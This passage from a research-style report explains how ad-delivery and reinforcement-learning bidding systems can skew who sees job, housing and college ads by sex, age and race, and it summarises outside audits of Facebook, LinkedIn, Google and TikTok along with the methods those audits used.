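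*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes some chance of permanent failure as typical for a simple choice among a few separate options, though the chance may be very small. Ad systems also don't learn about each group from scratch. Their predictions use many facts about each person, so data on men can correct a mistake about women. Slivkins and colleagues found that a greedy learner succeeds if the prediction is a weighted sum of such facts and people vary enough. If the only assumption is that similar people behave similarly, the learner can get stuck in almost every case. Commercial click predictors fit neither description neatly, so the theory doesn't settle how often they fail.

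*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) applied the idea to hiring. In its model, firms take turns hiring one candidate each, using shared records of how earlier hires turned out. The firms estimate skill separately for a majority and a minority group, which are in fact equally skilled. If every round has one candidate from each group, the firms correct their mistaken estimates, because eventually the majority candidate is weak, a firm hires the minority candidate instead, and all the firms learn from the result.

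When majority candidates greatly outnumber minority candidates, at least one majority candidate nearly always looks good enough, so the firms may never hire from the minority again. For 1,000 hires, the proof requires only about ten majority candidates for each minority candidate. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, 4,000 for each of several population ratios, permanent exclusion was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more frequent as the majority grew. An ad campaign that can afford only a few of the available impressions is in a similar position, since it can spend its whole budget on the group it already has data on.

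The usual fix is to add a bonus to the estimated value of people the software knows little about, and to shrink the bonus as data come in. In Komiyama and Noda's hiring model, this prevents permanent exclusion, even if the bonus ends once there is enough data. But someone has to pay for the experiments, and in that model the government does so through a subsidy. A college with an ad budget of $50 a day has little reason to spend some of it on improving predictions for other advertisers. Small random changes to bids, like those Meta made to collect training data, would not be enough to win ads for a group if the bid for that group had fallen to $5 and the price was $9.50.

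Slow learning can also hurt a small group by leaving a bad ad in place. For *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) bought Google search ads for 865 full names, about half with first names typical of Black Americans and half with first names typical of white Americans. A search for any of these names could bring up the same ad for government jobs. People rarely clicked on the ad, and Google's software usually stopped showing it once the software had enough data. After six weeks, 22% of the ads for Black names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% for white names.

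Click rates for the two groups of names were almost identical, at 0.53% and 0.56%. But people searched for the Black names less often, so the software learned more slowly. Among names with similar search volumes, the racial gap was no longer significant. Race here means the race suggested by the name in the search box, not the race of the person searching. A job ad beside a name does little harm, but earlier research had found that ads for criminal background checks appeared more often beside Black names.

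### Past delivery becomes training data

Even a bidder that keeps learning about everyone can preserve an old skew, because its past choices shape the records it learns from. With the invented prices of $7.50 for men and $9.50 for women, and λ at 2.5, the ad reaches 1,000 men and no women in the first week, and 20 of the men click. The next week, the price is $9 for both sexes. The software has learned that people who recently clicked on a career ad are twice as likely to click on another, so it predicts a 4% chance of a click for those 20 men and 2% for everyone else. It bids $16 for the 20 men and $8 for the rest. The ad now reaches only men, although women cost no more and are just as interested.

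Baumann describes how such feedback loops can make bias grow over time. People's own decisions can also be part of the loop. Komiyama and Noda note that workers who expect employers to underrate them have less reason to acquire skills, which would make the original inequality worse. Similarly, a woman who never sees information about STEM careers may never apply for a STEM job, and she will then appear in later data as a woman with no interest in the field.

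Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* that an employer can observe the performance only of the people it hired. This makes the loop hard to detect from the employer's own records, because a model may predict accurately for everyone in them and still be wrong about the people who weren't hired.

There is little direct evidence from ad platforms, because tracing a loop requires access to successive versions of the training data. *Discrimination through optimization* offers a hint by reporting that some ads had a skewed audience from the start of delivery, before viewers had responded to them. The platform must have based those first choices on something other than the ad's own results, and records of earlier ads are an obvious candidate.

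### The reward is not the benefit

The college with the bookkeeping course wants people to enrol, but it told the platform to pursue clicks. Suppose 3% of younger people click and 5% of those who click enrol, while 2% of older people click and 15% of those enrol. A thousand impressions then bring 1.5 enrolments from the younger group and 3 from the older one. At λ = 2 the software bids $15 for younger people and $10 for older ones. If the price is $12, it shows the ad only to younger people, even though they enrol half as often per impression.

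Here the college could improve both its results and its reach among older people by choosing enrolments as its goal. That wouldn't help if the people with the most to gain from the course were the least likely to enrol, perhaps because they doubted they could finish it. No platform records how much a course would have improved someone's life. Lambrecht and Tucker likewise say of their STEM ad that the auction allocates information by the return on advertising across all industries, without measuring how desirable it is for a particular person to receive it.

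Baumann gives a well-documented case from medicine. A widely used algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. As a result, it favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

The choice of reward also affects what counts as fair. Cimpean and colleagues describe a definition from earlier RL research that lets a system prefer one action to another only if the preferred action brings more reward. By that standard, the bidder that showed the course only to younger people was fair, because younger people clicked more. Cimpean and colleagues object that a higher reward doesn't always justify unequal treatment. Their example is a fraud detector that checks more transactions from one continent solely because fraud is more common there. With ads, a click can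 be a sign of harm, as when a problem gambler clicks on a casino's offer.

### Which causes need reinforcement learning?

None of the five is unique to RL, but RL can change how some of them work.

| Cause | Simplest system that has it | What RL can add |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A bidder with a fixed λ | Moves λ during the day, which changes who is affordable |
| All-or-nothing auctions | Any auction won by the highest bid | Larger differences, if RL sets a separate bid for each person |
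| Too little exploration | Any learner that sees only the results of its own choices | Caution about bids that are rare in old logs |
| Feedback from past delivery | Any model trained on past delivery | A policy whose bids produce the next set of logs |
| Reward differs from benefit | Any system with a measurable goal | Pursuit of the reward over days or weeks |

How RL can treat groups differently depends on what it controls. In designs that adjust one λ for a whole campaign, RL can't single out women, but it can still change their share of the audience. With the invented prices, if a bidder has money left at six in the evening and lowers λ from 2.5 to 2, it starts reaching women at that hour.

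A system that learns a price for each impression has more room to treat groups differently. Cai and colleagues' bidder took the user's cookie ID and location into account, so a similar system could directly learn to bid less for some groups. RL that chooses which ad each person sees, as at Tencent, could also directly learn to treat groups differently.

Offline RL may also make under-exploration worse, because it usually lowers its value estimates for bids that are rare in the logs. If the old software seldom bid enough to reach older women, the logs contain little evidence that higher bids would pay, and training discourages the new policy from trying them. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) supports part of this argument. In its bandit model, pessimistic learners settled on the worse option about as often as unbiased ones, so pessimism did nothing to encourage exploration. It is unknown whether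 this pessimism has shut any group out of a real ad campaign. The Facebook and Google experiments measured the output of whole ad systems, and the bandit results come from theory and simulation, so neither isolates the effect of an RL bidder.

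## Why does the advertiser not notice, even when race and sex are left out of the data?

The college can look up how many women saw its ad for the bookkeeping course, but not how much the software bid to reach them or how many auctions it lost. Meta hides bids, predicted action rates and the cost of reaching each person. Imana and colleagues note that Meta also doesn't report the race of the people who saw an ad.

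### What the reports leave out

Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns*, updated in June 2026, lists the ways an advertiser can divide up its results. For Google, the closest equivalent is Google's *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy*, written for a change in 2020 to the rules on housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers can get these results for such ads:

| Results by | Meta | Google |
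|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | Yes | Yes |
| Race | No | Not among the listed categories |
| Parental and marital status | No | Search and Display campaigns only |
| Place | Country, region or TV market | Down to ZIP code |

Meta's list has no exception for housing, job or credit ads, so an employer that isn't allowed to choose its audience by sex can still see the sex of the people it reached. On Google, an employer running a video campaign can't check whether its job ad is reaching parents, although competition from sellers of children's products could keep the ad from reaching them.

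Meta also lets an advertiser break down results by age and gender together, but not by gender and region or by gender and hour. If an ad reaches only men until six in the evening and both sexes afterwards, as in the earlier example of a falling λ, the gender report gives one figure for the whole period. An advertiser could find the change by downloading the running totals every hour and subtracting, but it would have to suspect a problem first. Meta doesn't break down sales and sign-ups on an advertiser's own website by region, so its reports show where the college's clicks came from but not where its enrolments did.

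An advertiser can't calculate a skew even from the gender report alone, because it doesn't include a baseline. Imana and colleagues didn't have Meta's baseline for their tests either, so they estimated it from the average results of their own ads.

An advertiser that did find a skew would have few ways to correct it. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* prohibits bid multipliers, which raise or lower bids for chosen groups, in housing, job and financial ads. Google likewise requires advertisers to remove demographic bid adjustments from housing, job and credit ads. These rules stop an employer from bidding less to reach women, but also from bidding more when women cost more to reach.

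### A narrower audience can look like a better campaign

At the invented prices used earlier, a thousand impressions cost $7.50 for men and $9.50 for women, and both groups have a 2% click rate. A campaign with $17 to spend can buy a thousand impressions from each group when λ is 2, but it buys only men's impressions when λ is 2.5.

| | λ at 2 | λ at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | $17 | $17 |
| Impressions | 2,000 | 2,267 |
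| Clicks | 40 | 45 |
| Cost per click | 42.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Women's share of impressions | 50% | 0% |

An advertiser that looks only at clicks and cost will see the cost per click fall by 12% and correctly conclude that the software is learning. The software has learned to stop buying the more expensive impressions.

An advertiser who opened the gender report would notice if no women had seen the ad, but a partial skew is easier to miss. Suppose the price for women varies evenly between $7 and $12, which still averages $9.50. A bid of $8 wins all the men's impressions and the cheapest fifth of the women's, at an average of $7.50. The report shows a cost of 37.5 cents per click for both sexes, with five times as many impressions for men. The advertiser never sees the auctions that the ad lost at $9 or $11, and could reasonably suppose that fewer women were online. Lambrecht and Tucker's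 STEM ad produced this pattern on Facebook.

### Many harmless inputs add up

Advertisers may also trust the software because nobody has set it to target a particular group. Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, a blog post for people who buy Meta ads, describes Meta apparently opening its algorithmic audience tools to housing, job and credit ads. Loomer understood why Meta had stopped advertisers from isolating people by age or gender, but did not see how an algorithmic audience could discriminate and expected it to do the opposite.

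One way the system could still discriminate is through a proxy for race or sex, and some proxies are obvious. After Facebook removed a set of sensitive interest categories, The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) found that clear substitutes were still available. Facebook's tools had suggested the television channel BET and the magazine *Essence* to advertisers who searched for "African American culture".

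A substitute can even be more precise than the category it replaces. Facebook dropped its "African American (US)" targeting option in August 2020 but still offered one called "African-American Culture". Zang found in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* that the culture option contained 75% fewer white users than the one Facebook dropped.

An engineer can delete an obvious proxy, but weak ones are harder to deal with because there are so many. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men follow a certain shop. Guessing a user's sex from that fact alone would be right 60% of the time. With 21 such facts, each independent of the others within each sex, guessing the sex that most of them suggest would be right about 83% of the time, and with 101 facts, about 98%. Real habits overlap, so a model would need more of them to be as accurate, but a large ad system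 can have thousands or even millions of inputs.

A model can learn to infer sex without being told to. If women click on an ad more often than men, habits common among women help to predict clicks, so training gives those habits weight. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) explains that a model will reconstruct a missing trait from other inputs whenever the trait is useful for its task. The paper also points out that, even without proxies, a model that minimises its total error will fit the majority better than a minority, and deleting a column of data doesn't change that.

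The inputs are harder still to inspect once a neural network has turned them into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a person's past behaviour. Real embeddings are much longer than this invented one, which has two numbers:

| Person | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who uses the app a lot | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Man who uses the app a lot | 9 | 11 | −2 |
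| Woman who uses it a little | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Man who uses it a little | 3 | 5 | −2 |

For example, a model's embedding of a person, the list of numbers it uses to represent them, might include two numbers that mostly reflect how much the person uses the app. Neither is a good guide to sex on its own, but the difference between them gives the person's sex every time, and a later layer of the network can easily subtract one from the other. An engineer who checked the numbers one by one could miss this. Finding such combinations requires access to the model, which advertisers don't have. Even Meta's Variance Reduction System, built to correct skewed audiences, receives an embedding of each viewer instead of the viewer's sex or race.

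### What happened when Facebook removed the traits

In March 2019 Facebook (now Meta) settled several lawsuits over discrimination in housing, job and credit ads. The groups that sued included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Fair Housing Alliance (Eidelson and Frier, 2019, *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in 'Historic' Legal Accord*). For these ads, Facebook agreed to end targeting by age, gender and ZIP code, and to change its Lookalike Audiences tool.

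An advertiser gives the Lookalike tool a source list, such as its existing customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. The ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief*, which contains the settlement terms, set out what the modified tool could use:

- **Removed:** age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and the profile field "interested in".
- **Still allowed:** country, region, profession, field of study and most behaviour on the platform, including the ads, apps and pages that people used.

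Race was not on either list. The company named the modified tool Special Ad Audiences and kept the original for other kinds of ads, so researchers could put the same source list into both tools and see how much difference the removed fields made.

In late 2019, Sapiezynski and colleagues used New York voter records to make seven lists of 10,000 people, ranging from no men to all men. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each limited to the 1% of the US population most similar to the list, or about 2.3 million people. They then showed both kinds of audience the same ad for Google's search engine. They needed a neutral ad because Facebook automatically recognised housing, job and credit ads and would not have let them use Lookalike audiences for those.

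With a source list of only women, the ad's audience was 96.1% female using the Lookalike tool and 91.2% female using the Special Ad tool. With a list of only men, the audience was over 99% male using Lookalike and over 95% male using Special Ad. For some mixed lists, the two tools' results were statistically indistinguishable.

These percentages describe the people who saw the ad, so they include the effects of delivery. A half-male source list led to a Lookalike audience about 70% male, possibly because of prices or Facebook's delivery system. Those influences applied to both tools, so they don't explain why removing the fields made so little difference.

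The results for age were similar. The researchers made six lists, each from a single age group, and both tools reproduced the age of the source list. The tools differed most for people over 65, where the Special Ad tool's audience was about six years younger on average.

The researchers needed another method for race, because Facebook's reports didn't include it. They used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day, without running any ads. In their example, a reference list of white voters from North Carolina had an estimated reach of 81,000. A Lookalike audience had an estimated reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000 when they excluded everyone on the reference list. The Lookalike audience therefore included about 37,000 of the 81,000 white voters, or 46%. Repeating the calculation with a list of Black voters shows which group the tool favoured.

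| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list included | Share of white reference list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Given a source list of Black voters, the Lookalike tool produced an audience that included Black people at 3.8 times the rate of white people, and the Special Ad tool produced one that included them at 5.1 times the rate. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with other random source lists, the Special Ad tool was slightly more skewed than the Lookalike tool for Black voters, and the difference was statistically significant. The tools did not differ significantly for white voters.

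The race results are less certain than those for sex, because most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists and their race is unknown. But in Zang's separate tests, in January 2020 and January 2021, both tools also reproduced the racial make-up of the source list. The skew was larger when the people on the list had names or ZIP codes typical of their race, even though the Special Ad tool was not supposed to use ZIP codes when looking for similar people.

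Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested what happens when an employer tries to recruit people like its present staff, with Facebook as the employer. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, of which 11,000 matched real accounts. They made one Special Ad audience from this list and another from random phone numbers, then showed both audiences the same job ad.

The audience based on Facebook's employees was 88% male, compared with 54% for the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the employee-based audience and 15% of the random one. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the ad's audience was even more male than the workforce it was supposed to resemble. This was one experiment with an unusual employer, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, an employer could have followed Facebook's rules, used the tool designed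 to prevent discrimination, and ended up advertising mostly to men, many of them young.

Fixing the audience tool would not have fixed the skew in delivery either. When the ads targeted a random audience, men made up 54% of the people shown a generic job ad, 66% of those shown an ad for artificial intelligence jobs, and 28% of those shown an ad for supermarket jobs.

The settlement removed the profile fields but left the behavioural data, which contained most of the same information. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly, but they suggested withdrawing the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to withdraw it for housing ads by the end of that year. Under its current rules, Meta does not offer Lookalike audiences for housing, job or financial ads.

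The audit shows how much behavioural data can reveal about sex, age and probably race. Neither tool is a reinforcement-learning bidder, but an RL system that receives similar data could learn from the same patterns.

### Why an RL policy is harder to read than a score

A click predictor gives each person a score, so an engineer can enter the data for two similar people and compare their scores. The engineer can also check the predictions against actual clicks. If the model predicts a 2% click rate for 1,000 people, about 20 of them should click.

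A bid is harder to check because it depends partly on an estimate of what the remaining budget could buy later in the day. If a policy bids too little at ten in the morning to show a woman the ad, that may have been a sensible way to save money for the evening. Nobody can observe how the day would have gone with a higher bid.

The differences between individual bids can also be tiny. Suppose a system that sets a separate price for each person bids $10 per thousand impressions for men and $9.70 for women, a difference of three hundredths of a cent per impression. If the prices needed to win are spread evenly between $5 and $15, it wins 50% of the auctions for men and 47% of those for women. After 1,000 auctions for each group, the gap is about 30 impressions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. After 100,000 auctions each, the gap is about 3,000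 impressions, too large to plausibly be chance. The platform has records on that scale, but a small advertiser may never buy enough impressions to detect the difference.

The result of testing an RL policy also applies only to the budget and time of the test. An engineer who tested the campaign with the falling λ at seven in the evening would find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues' bidder used seven figures to describe the state of a campaign, and dividing each into five levels would give 78,125 situations to test. In a live system, Imana and colleagues observed that the Variance Reduction System began to affect an ad's audience only after a few hours of delivery.

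Some RL designs, such as Meta's tuned formula, are much easier to inspect than others. In a bidder that adjusts a single λ for the whole campaign, engineers can examine the click predictor and the changes in λ separately. To work out who will see the ad, they would still need to know what other advertisers bid for each group.

Retraining can make these checks outdated. If a company approves a policy in March and retrains it in April on the March logs, it has a new policy to test. Retraining the click predictor separately can also change an ad's audience, even if the bidding policy stays the same.

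## What have outside tests of live platforms found?

Researchers outside the ad companies can't read a policy's bids or test it after each retraining, but they can open accounts and buy ads. Some have posed as users and recorded the ads they received. Others have bought pairs of similar ads and compared the audiences they reached, which has given much stronger evidence about delivery.

### Fake profiles

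In 2015, Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta described AdFisher, a tool that ran automated experiments on Google accounts. They found that accounts set to female received fewer ads for high-paying jobs than accounts set to male.

The experiment couldn't show whether the advertiser had asked for men, shops had outbid it for women, or Google's software had predicted that women wouldn't click. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that the method couldn't separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from that of competition between advertisers or users' own activity. The ads a fake profile receives depend on every advertiser's targeting and bids as well as the platform's delivery.

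### The paired-ad test

Testers who buy the ads themselves know the targeting, so they can rule it out as a cause. Running two ads at once deals with several other explanations. Suppose the college in Chicago wants to know whether Instagram treats its bookkeeping course differently from its welding course. A paired-ad test would go like this:

1. The college makes two ads with the same layout and wording, apart from the course.
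2. It gives them the same eligible audience, goal, budget and bid settings.
3. It waits until Meta has approved both ads, then starts and stops them together.
4. It downloads the number of men and women each ad reached.
5. It compares women's share of the two audiences.

If more men than women are online that evening, or shops are paying extra to reach women, those conditions apply to both ads. A difference between the two audiences must therefore have something to do with the ads and how the platform handled them.

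It could also be chance, so testers calculate how large the difference is compared with ordinary random variation:

**Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]**

Here s₁ and s₂ are women's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and s is women's share of both audiences combined. Suppose each ad reaches 2,000 people, and women make up 55% of the bookkeeping audience and 50% of the welding audience. Z is then 0.05 ÷ 0.0158, or about 3.2. If the platform treated the ads alike, a Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the college could be fairly confident that the difference is real. With 200 people per ad, the same five-point gap gives a Z of 1.0, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

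The formula assumes that the people reached are independent of one another. Testers can't fully check this, because only the platform knows whether the same person saw both ads.

The test compares the ads with each other because an even split is often the wrong baseline. For their 2025 test of Meta's Variance Reduction System, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white people. Meta matched a larger share of some groups to accounts than others, so the matched audience was about 55% female and 57% white before any ad ran. If 55% of the people in that audience who saw an ad were women, its delivery would have no gender skew.

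### Inferring race from a map

Meta's ad reports leave out race, but *Discrimination through optimization*, a 2019 study by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, estimated the racial makeup of each ad's audience from the reports' breakdown by television market.

North Carolina publishes its voter register, which includes each voter's name, address and self-reported race. Ali's team selected 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington markets and 400,000 Black voters from four other markets, including Charlotte and Greensboro. They uploaded these names to Facebook as a single audience. If Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen an ad targeted at this audience, that person was almost certainly one of the Black voters on the list.

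This creates a new problem, because people in Charlotte may differ from people in Raleigh in other ways. Suppose a rental ad appeals more to people in the Charlotte group of markets, whatever their race, and 60% of the people it reaches live there. The ad would appear to reach an audience that is 60% Black. The team therefore made a second list with the races reversed, using white voters from Charlotte and Black voters from Raleigh. On that list, the same ad would appear to reach an audience that is 40% Black. Averaging the two results gives 50%, which removes the false racial skew.

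About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen markets, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved, and the team had to exclude them. The method also covers only voters registered as Black or white, who make up 93% of the North Carolina voter file. Testers elsewhere often have to estimate race from less direct information, and *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* examines how errors in those estimates affect a paired-ad test.

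### Same audience, different ads

Ali's team spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads. After the budget experiment described earlier, they varied the ads' content while keeping the budget the same within each experiment.

The researchers began with ads for a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics site, both open to all adults in the target audience. When the ads had a blank image and no text, so that only the link differed, men made up 48% of the people shown the bodybuilding ad and 40% of those shown the cosmetics ad. Adding text or a headline changed little. When the researchers added pictures, the bodybuilding ad's viewers became more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's more than 90% female.

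Two further experiments make it unlikely that Facebook learned this from the first viewers' clicks. In one, the team let the ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

In the other, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw plain white squares but software could still read the faint image. Invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached a higher share of men than those of stereotypically female subjects, at about 43% and 39% in an audience of random phone numbers, and roughly 60% and 45% among all US users. In each case, the split was about the same as for the visible versions. Viewers couldn't have caused this difference, since they had nothing to react to. Facebook must have been analysing the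 pictures automatically and using the result to decide who saw the ads.

The team then tried realistic job ads. They advertised 11 kinds of work, with five different pictures for each, to the same audience for 24 hours:

- Ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white.
- Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female.
- Ads for janitors reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.
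- Ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

Facebook delivered similarly lopsided audiences in Britain, where Global Witness, a campaign group, found that men made up 96% of the people shown an ad for mechanics.

In housing ads, Ali's team varied whether a home was for rent or for sale and whether it was cheap or luxurious. With the same targeting and budget, the estimated share of Black people in the audience ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to over 72% for luxury rentals. A generic ad linking to Google's home page, which ran at the same time, also reached an audience that was about 72% Black. Compared with that ad, the luxury rentals had hardly any skew, while the Black share of the audience for the cheap houses was about 20 percentage points lower.

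These results describe particular ads, and another lumber company's ad might reach a different audience. The experiments also couldn't show which feature of a housing ad Facebook's software had responded to. Differences in qualifications might explain the job ad results, because lumber jobs and supermarket jobs require different skills. If more of the men in the audience had forestry experience, an algorithm that selected for qualifications would also have shown men more lumber ads.

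### Similar jobs at different companies

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their 2021 test to answer that defence. US law allows employers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, so they paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women. Driving for Domino's, a pizza chain, requires similar skills to driving for Instacart, a grocery delivery service, but nearly all of Domino's drivers were men and over half of Instacart's were women. If a platform had learned only who was qualified, the two ads should have reached similar audiences.

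They ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences per pair and a budget of $50 per ad. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so they used the geographical method again, drawing male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half.

| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women | Tests with significant skew, Facebook | Tests with significant skew, LinkedIn |
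|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% male) | Instacart (over 50% female) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% female) | Netflix (35% female in technical jobs) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (car dealers: 18% female) | Reeds Jewelers (jewellery shops: 62% female) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the skew followed the existing workforce every time. For example, the Netflix ad's audience had a higher share of women than the Nvidia ad's. The exception on LinkedIn only just passed the 5% significance threshold, with a Z of 2.15, and the paper describes its direction inconsistently. It may well have been chance, since nine independent tests with no real skew would produce at least one result past that threshold about 37% of the time.

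The LinkedIn result favors the company, but it is weaker evidence than the Facebook result. LinkedIn hides the county when only one or two people there have seen an ad, so the researchers couldn't infer the sex behind 31% to 44% of the impressions in the audience for which they give details. That left 305 to 512 usable impressions per ad. With so few, two ads have to differ by about six to eight percentage points for the test to detect a skew, so a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

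The ads on the two platforms also differed slightly. All the LinkedIn ads had generic headlines, while the Facebook ads for drivers and sales staff used phrases from the real job descriptions. The software-engineering ads suggest that this made little difference, because Facebook's results for them were similar when the researchers used generic headlines.

The pairing controls for qualifications but not for interest. If women are more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, even an accurate click predictor would produce the same pattern. Imana and colleagues argue that this explanation might not be a legal excuse, since the law's exception covers qualifications, not a platform's wish for more clicks. The Intercept (2021) reported the study as evidence that Facebook could be violating federal anti-discrimination law.

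The researchers first ran the ads on both platforms with conversions as the goal, meaning actions such as job applications. They then repeated the Facebook tests with reach as the goal, which tells the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps between the paired ads shrank, but the skew was still significant in seven of the nine tests. An employer that chose reach to reduce the skew might have received fewer applications.

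### For-profit and public colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested college ads on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024 for *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. At the time, Meta's special rules for housing, job and credit ads didn't cover college ads, which later became the subject of a lawsuit against the company.

The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students made up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have historically aimed their marketing at racial minorities, and studies have also found that their students earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. An algorithm that learned from past responses to college ads might therefore steer Black people towards worse opportunities.

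To make the opportunities look alike, the researchers chose colleges that offered online degrees and, for the most part, admitted at least half of their applicants. Each ad showed the campus or the college's logo, with no faces, and the headlines differed only in the college's name. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. The researchers ran every pair of ads twice, swapping the regions from which they took the Black and white voters.

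They then repeated the tests with ads the colleges had actually used. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often and the public colleges' ads showed white faces more often, so the researchers chose examples that followed this pattern. The table gives the Black share of the for-profit college's audience minus that of the public college's, in percentage points, for both versions of the audience.

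| Pair | Neutral ads | Colleges' own ads |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the two-point gap. The neutral ads better isolate the effect of the college, because they differed in almost nothing else. Their gaps were modest. If half the people who saw the Colorado State ad had been Black, about 56.5% of those who saw the Strayer ad would have been. The larger gaps in the last column reflect both the colleges' choice of pictures and Meta's response to them, and the test can't show how much each contributed.

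The researchers also ran ads for three for-profit colleges, DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, which were on a US government list of institutions that had faced lawsuits or fines for deceptive marketing. They again compared each with a public college, using the colleges' own ads. In one test, the audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public college's ad. Another pair had a significant gap of about five points, and the third had a gap of only one or two points, which could have been chance.

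### A much larger sample from inside Meta

Outside tests cover few ads because they are expensive. The 2021 job-ad study cost nearly $5,000 and tested only three kinds of job. Meta can study ordinary advertisers' campaigns on a scale that no university could afford.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which an advertiser compares two or more versions of a campaign. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. Meta randomly decides which version each user is eligible to see, but its delivery system then chooses which of those users see it. The researchers compared the sex, age, device and language, among other things, of the people each version reached, as well as the 72 numbers in the embedding that Meta uses to rank ads.

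Many advertisers had deliberately given the versions different audiences or budgets, so the most useful results come from 46,912 tests in which the versions had the same goal, targeting, budget and bid settings. The researchers counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, which is about ten percentage points for a trait that half the people have, such as being male. When the goal was conversions, 14.4% of comparisons exceeded this level, compared with 5.1% when the goal was awareness, which includes reach.

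Burtch and colleagues describe these differences as intentional. To learn which ad will sell more shoes, an advertiser needs to know how each performs with the audience Meta would find for it. The differences nearly vanished in 20 tests that had awareness as their goal, used a single still picture and showed the ad to each person about once. This supports the idea that optimization causes most of the differences, although the sample is small.

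This study found that different ads reached different audiences across tens of thousands of real campaigns, which partly addresses the objection that researchers' own ads may be unusual. However, it didn't measure race, and its overall percentages combine sex and age with dozens of other traits, so they don't show how often job ads fail to reach women.

### Google and TikTok

There is less evidence from other platforms. On Google Search, *Into the Unknown* examined two campaigns for a US state agency that helps small-business owners. Both ran for 31 weeks in 2024 with the same ads, keywords, location and average daily budget of $65. The agency's marketing firm set Google's automated bidding to maximise clicks in one campaign and conversions in the other. A conversion meant a second click, on a useful link within the agency's website.

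Among people whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign. Men clicked on the ad more often than women in the clicks campaign, and women were marginally more likely to convert in the conversions campaign. Each campaign therefore showed the ad more to the sex that responded better by its own measure, although the skew towards women was small and changed direction from week to week.

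This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an automated bidder, because the two campaigns differed only in the bidder's goal. But they were ordinary marketing campaigns, and the people searching were not randomly divided between them. The researchers say they can't isolate the cause of the skew. Price may also have contributed. When they later ran separate campaigns for men and women and spent almost equal amounts on each, men still received 52.2% of the impressions under the clicks goal, because it cost more to show the ad to women.

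On TikTok, researchers have returned to fake profiles. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok advertises to minors, describes how auditors usually start with a question and then script profiles and actions to imitate realistic users. For *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), Sabri, Mai and colleagues ran 56 automated accounts on 12 phones in March and April 2026 and recorded over 80,000 videos, about 30% of which were ads.

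They used 24 of the accounts to study age, sex and the price of the phone:

| Accounts compared | Ads as a share of videos | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 and aged 46 | 34.5% and 28.4% | Yes |
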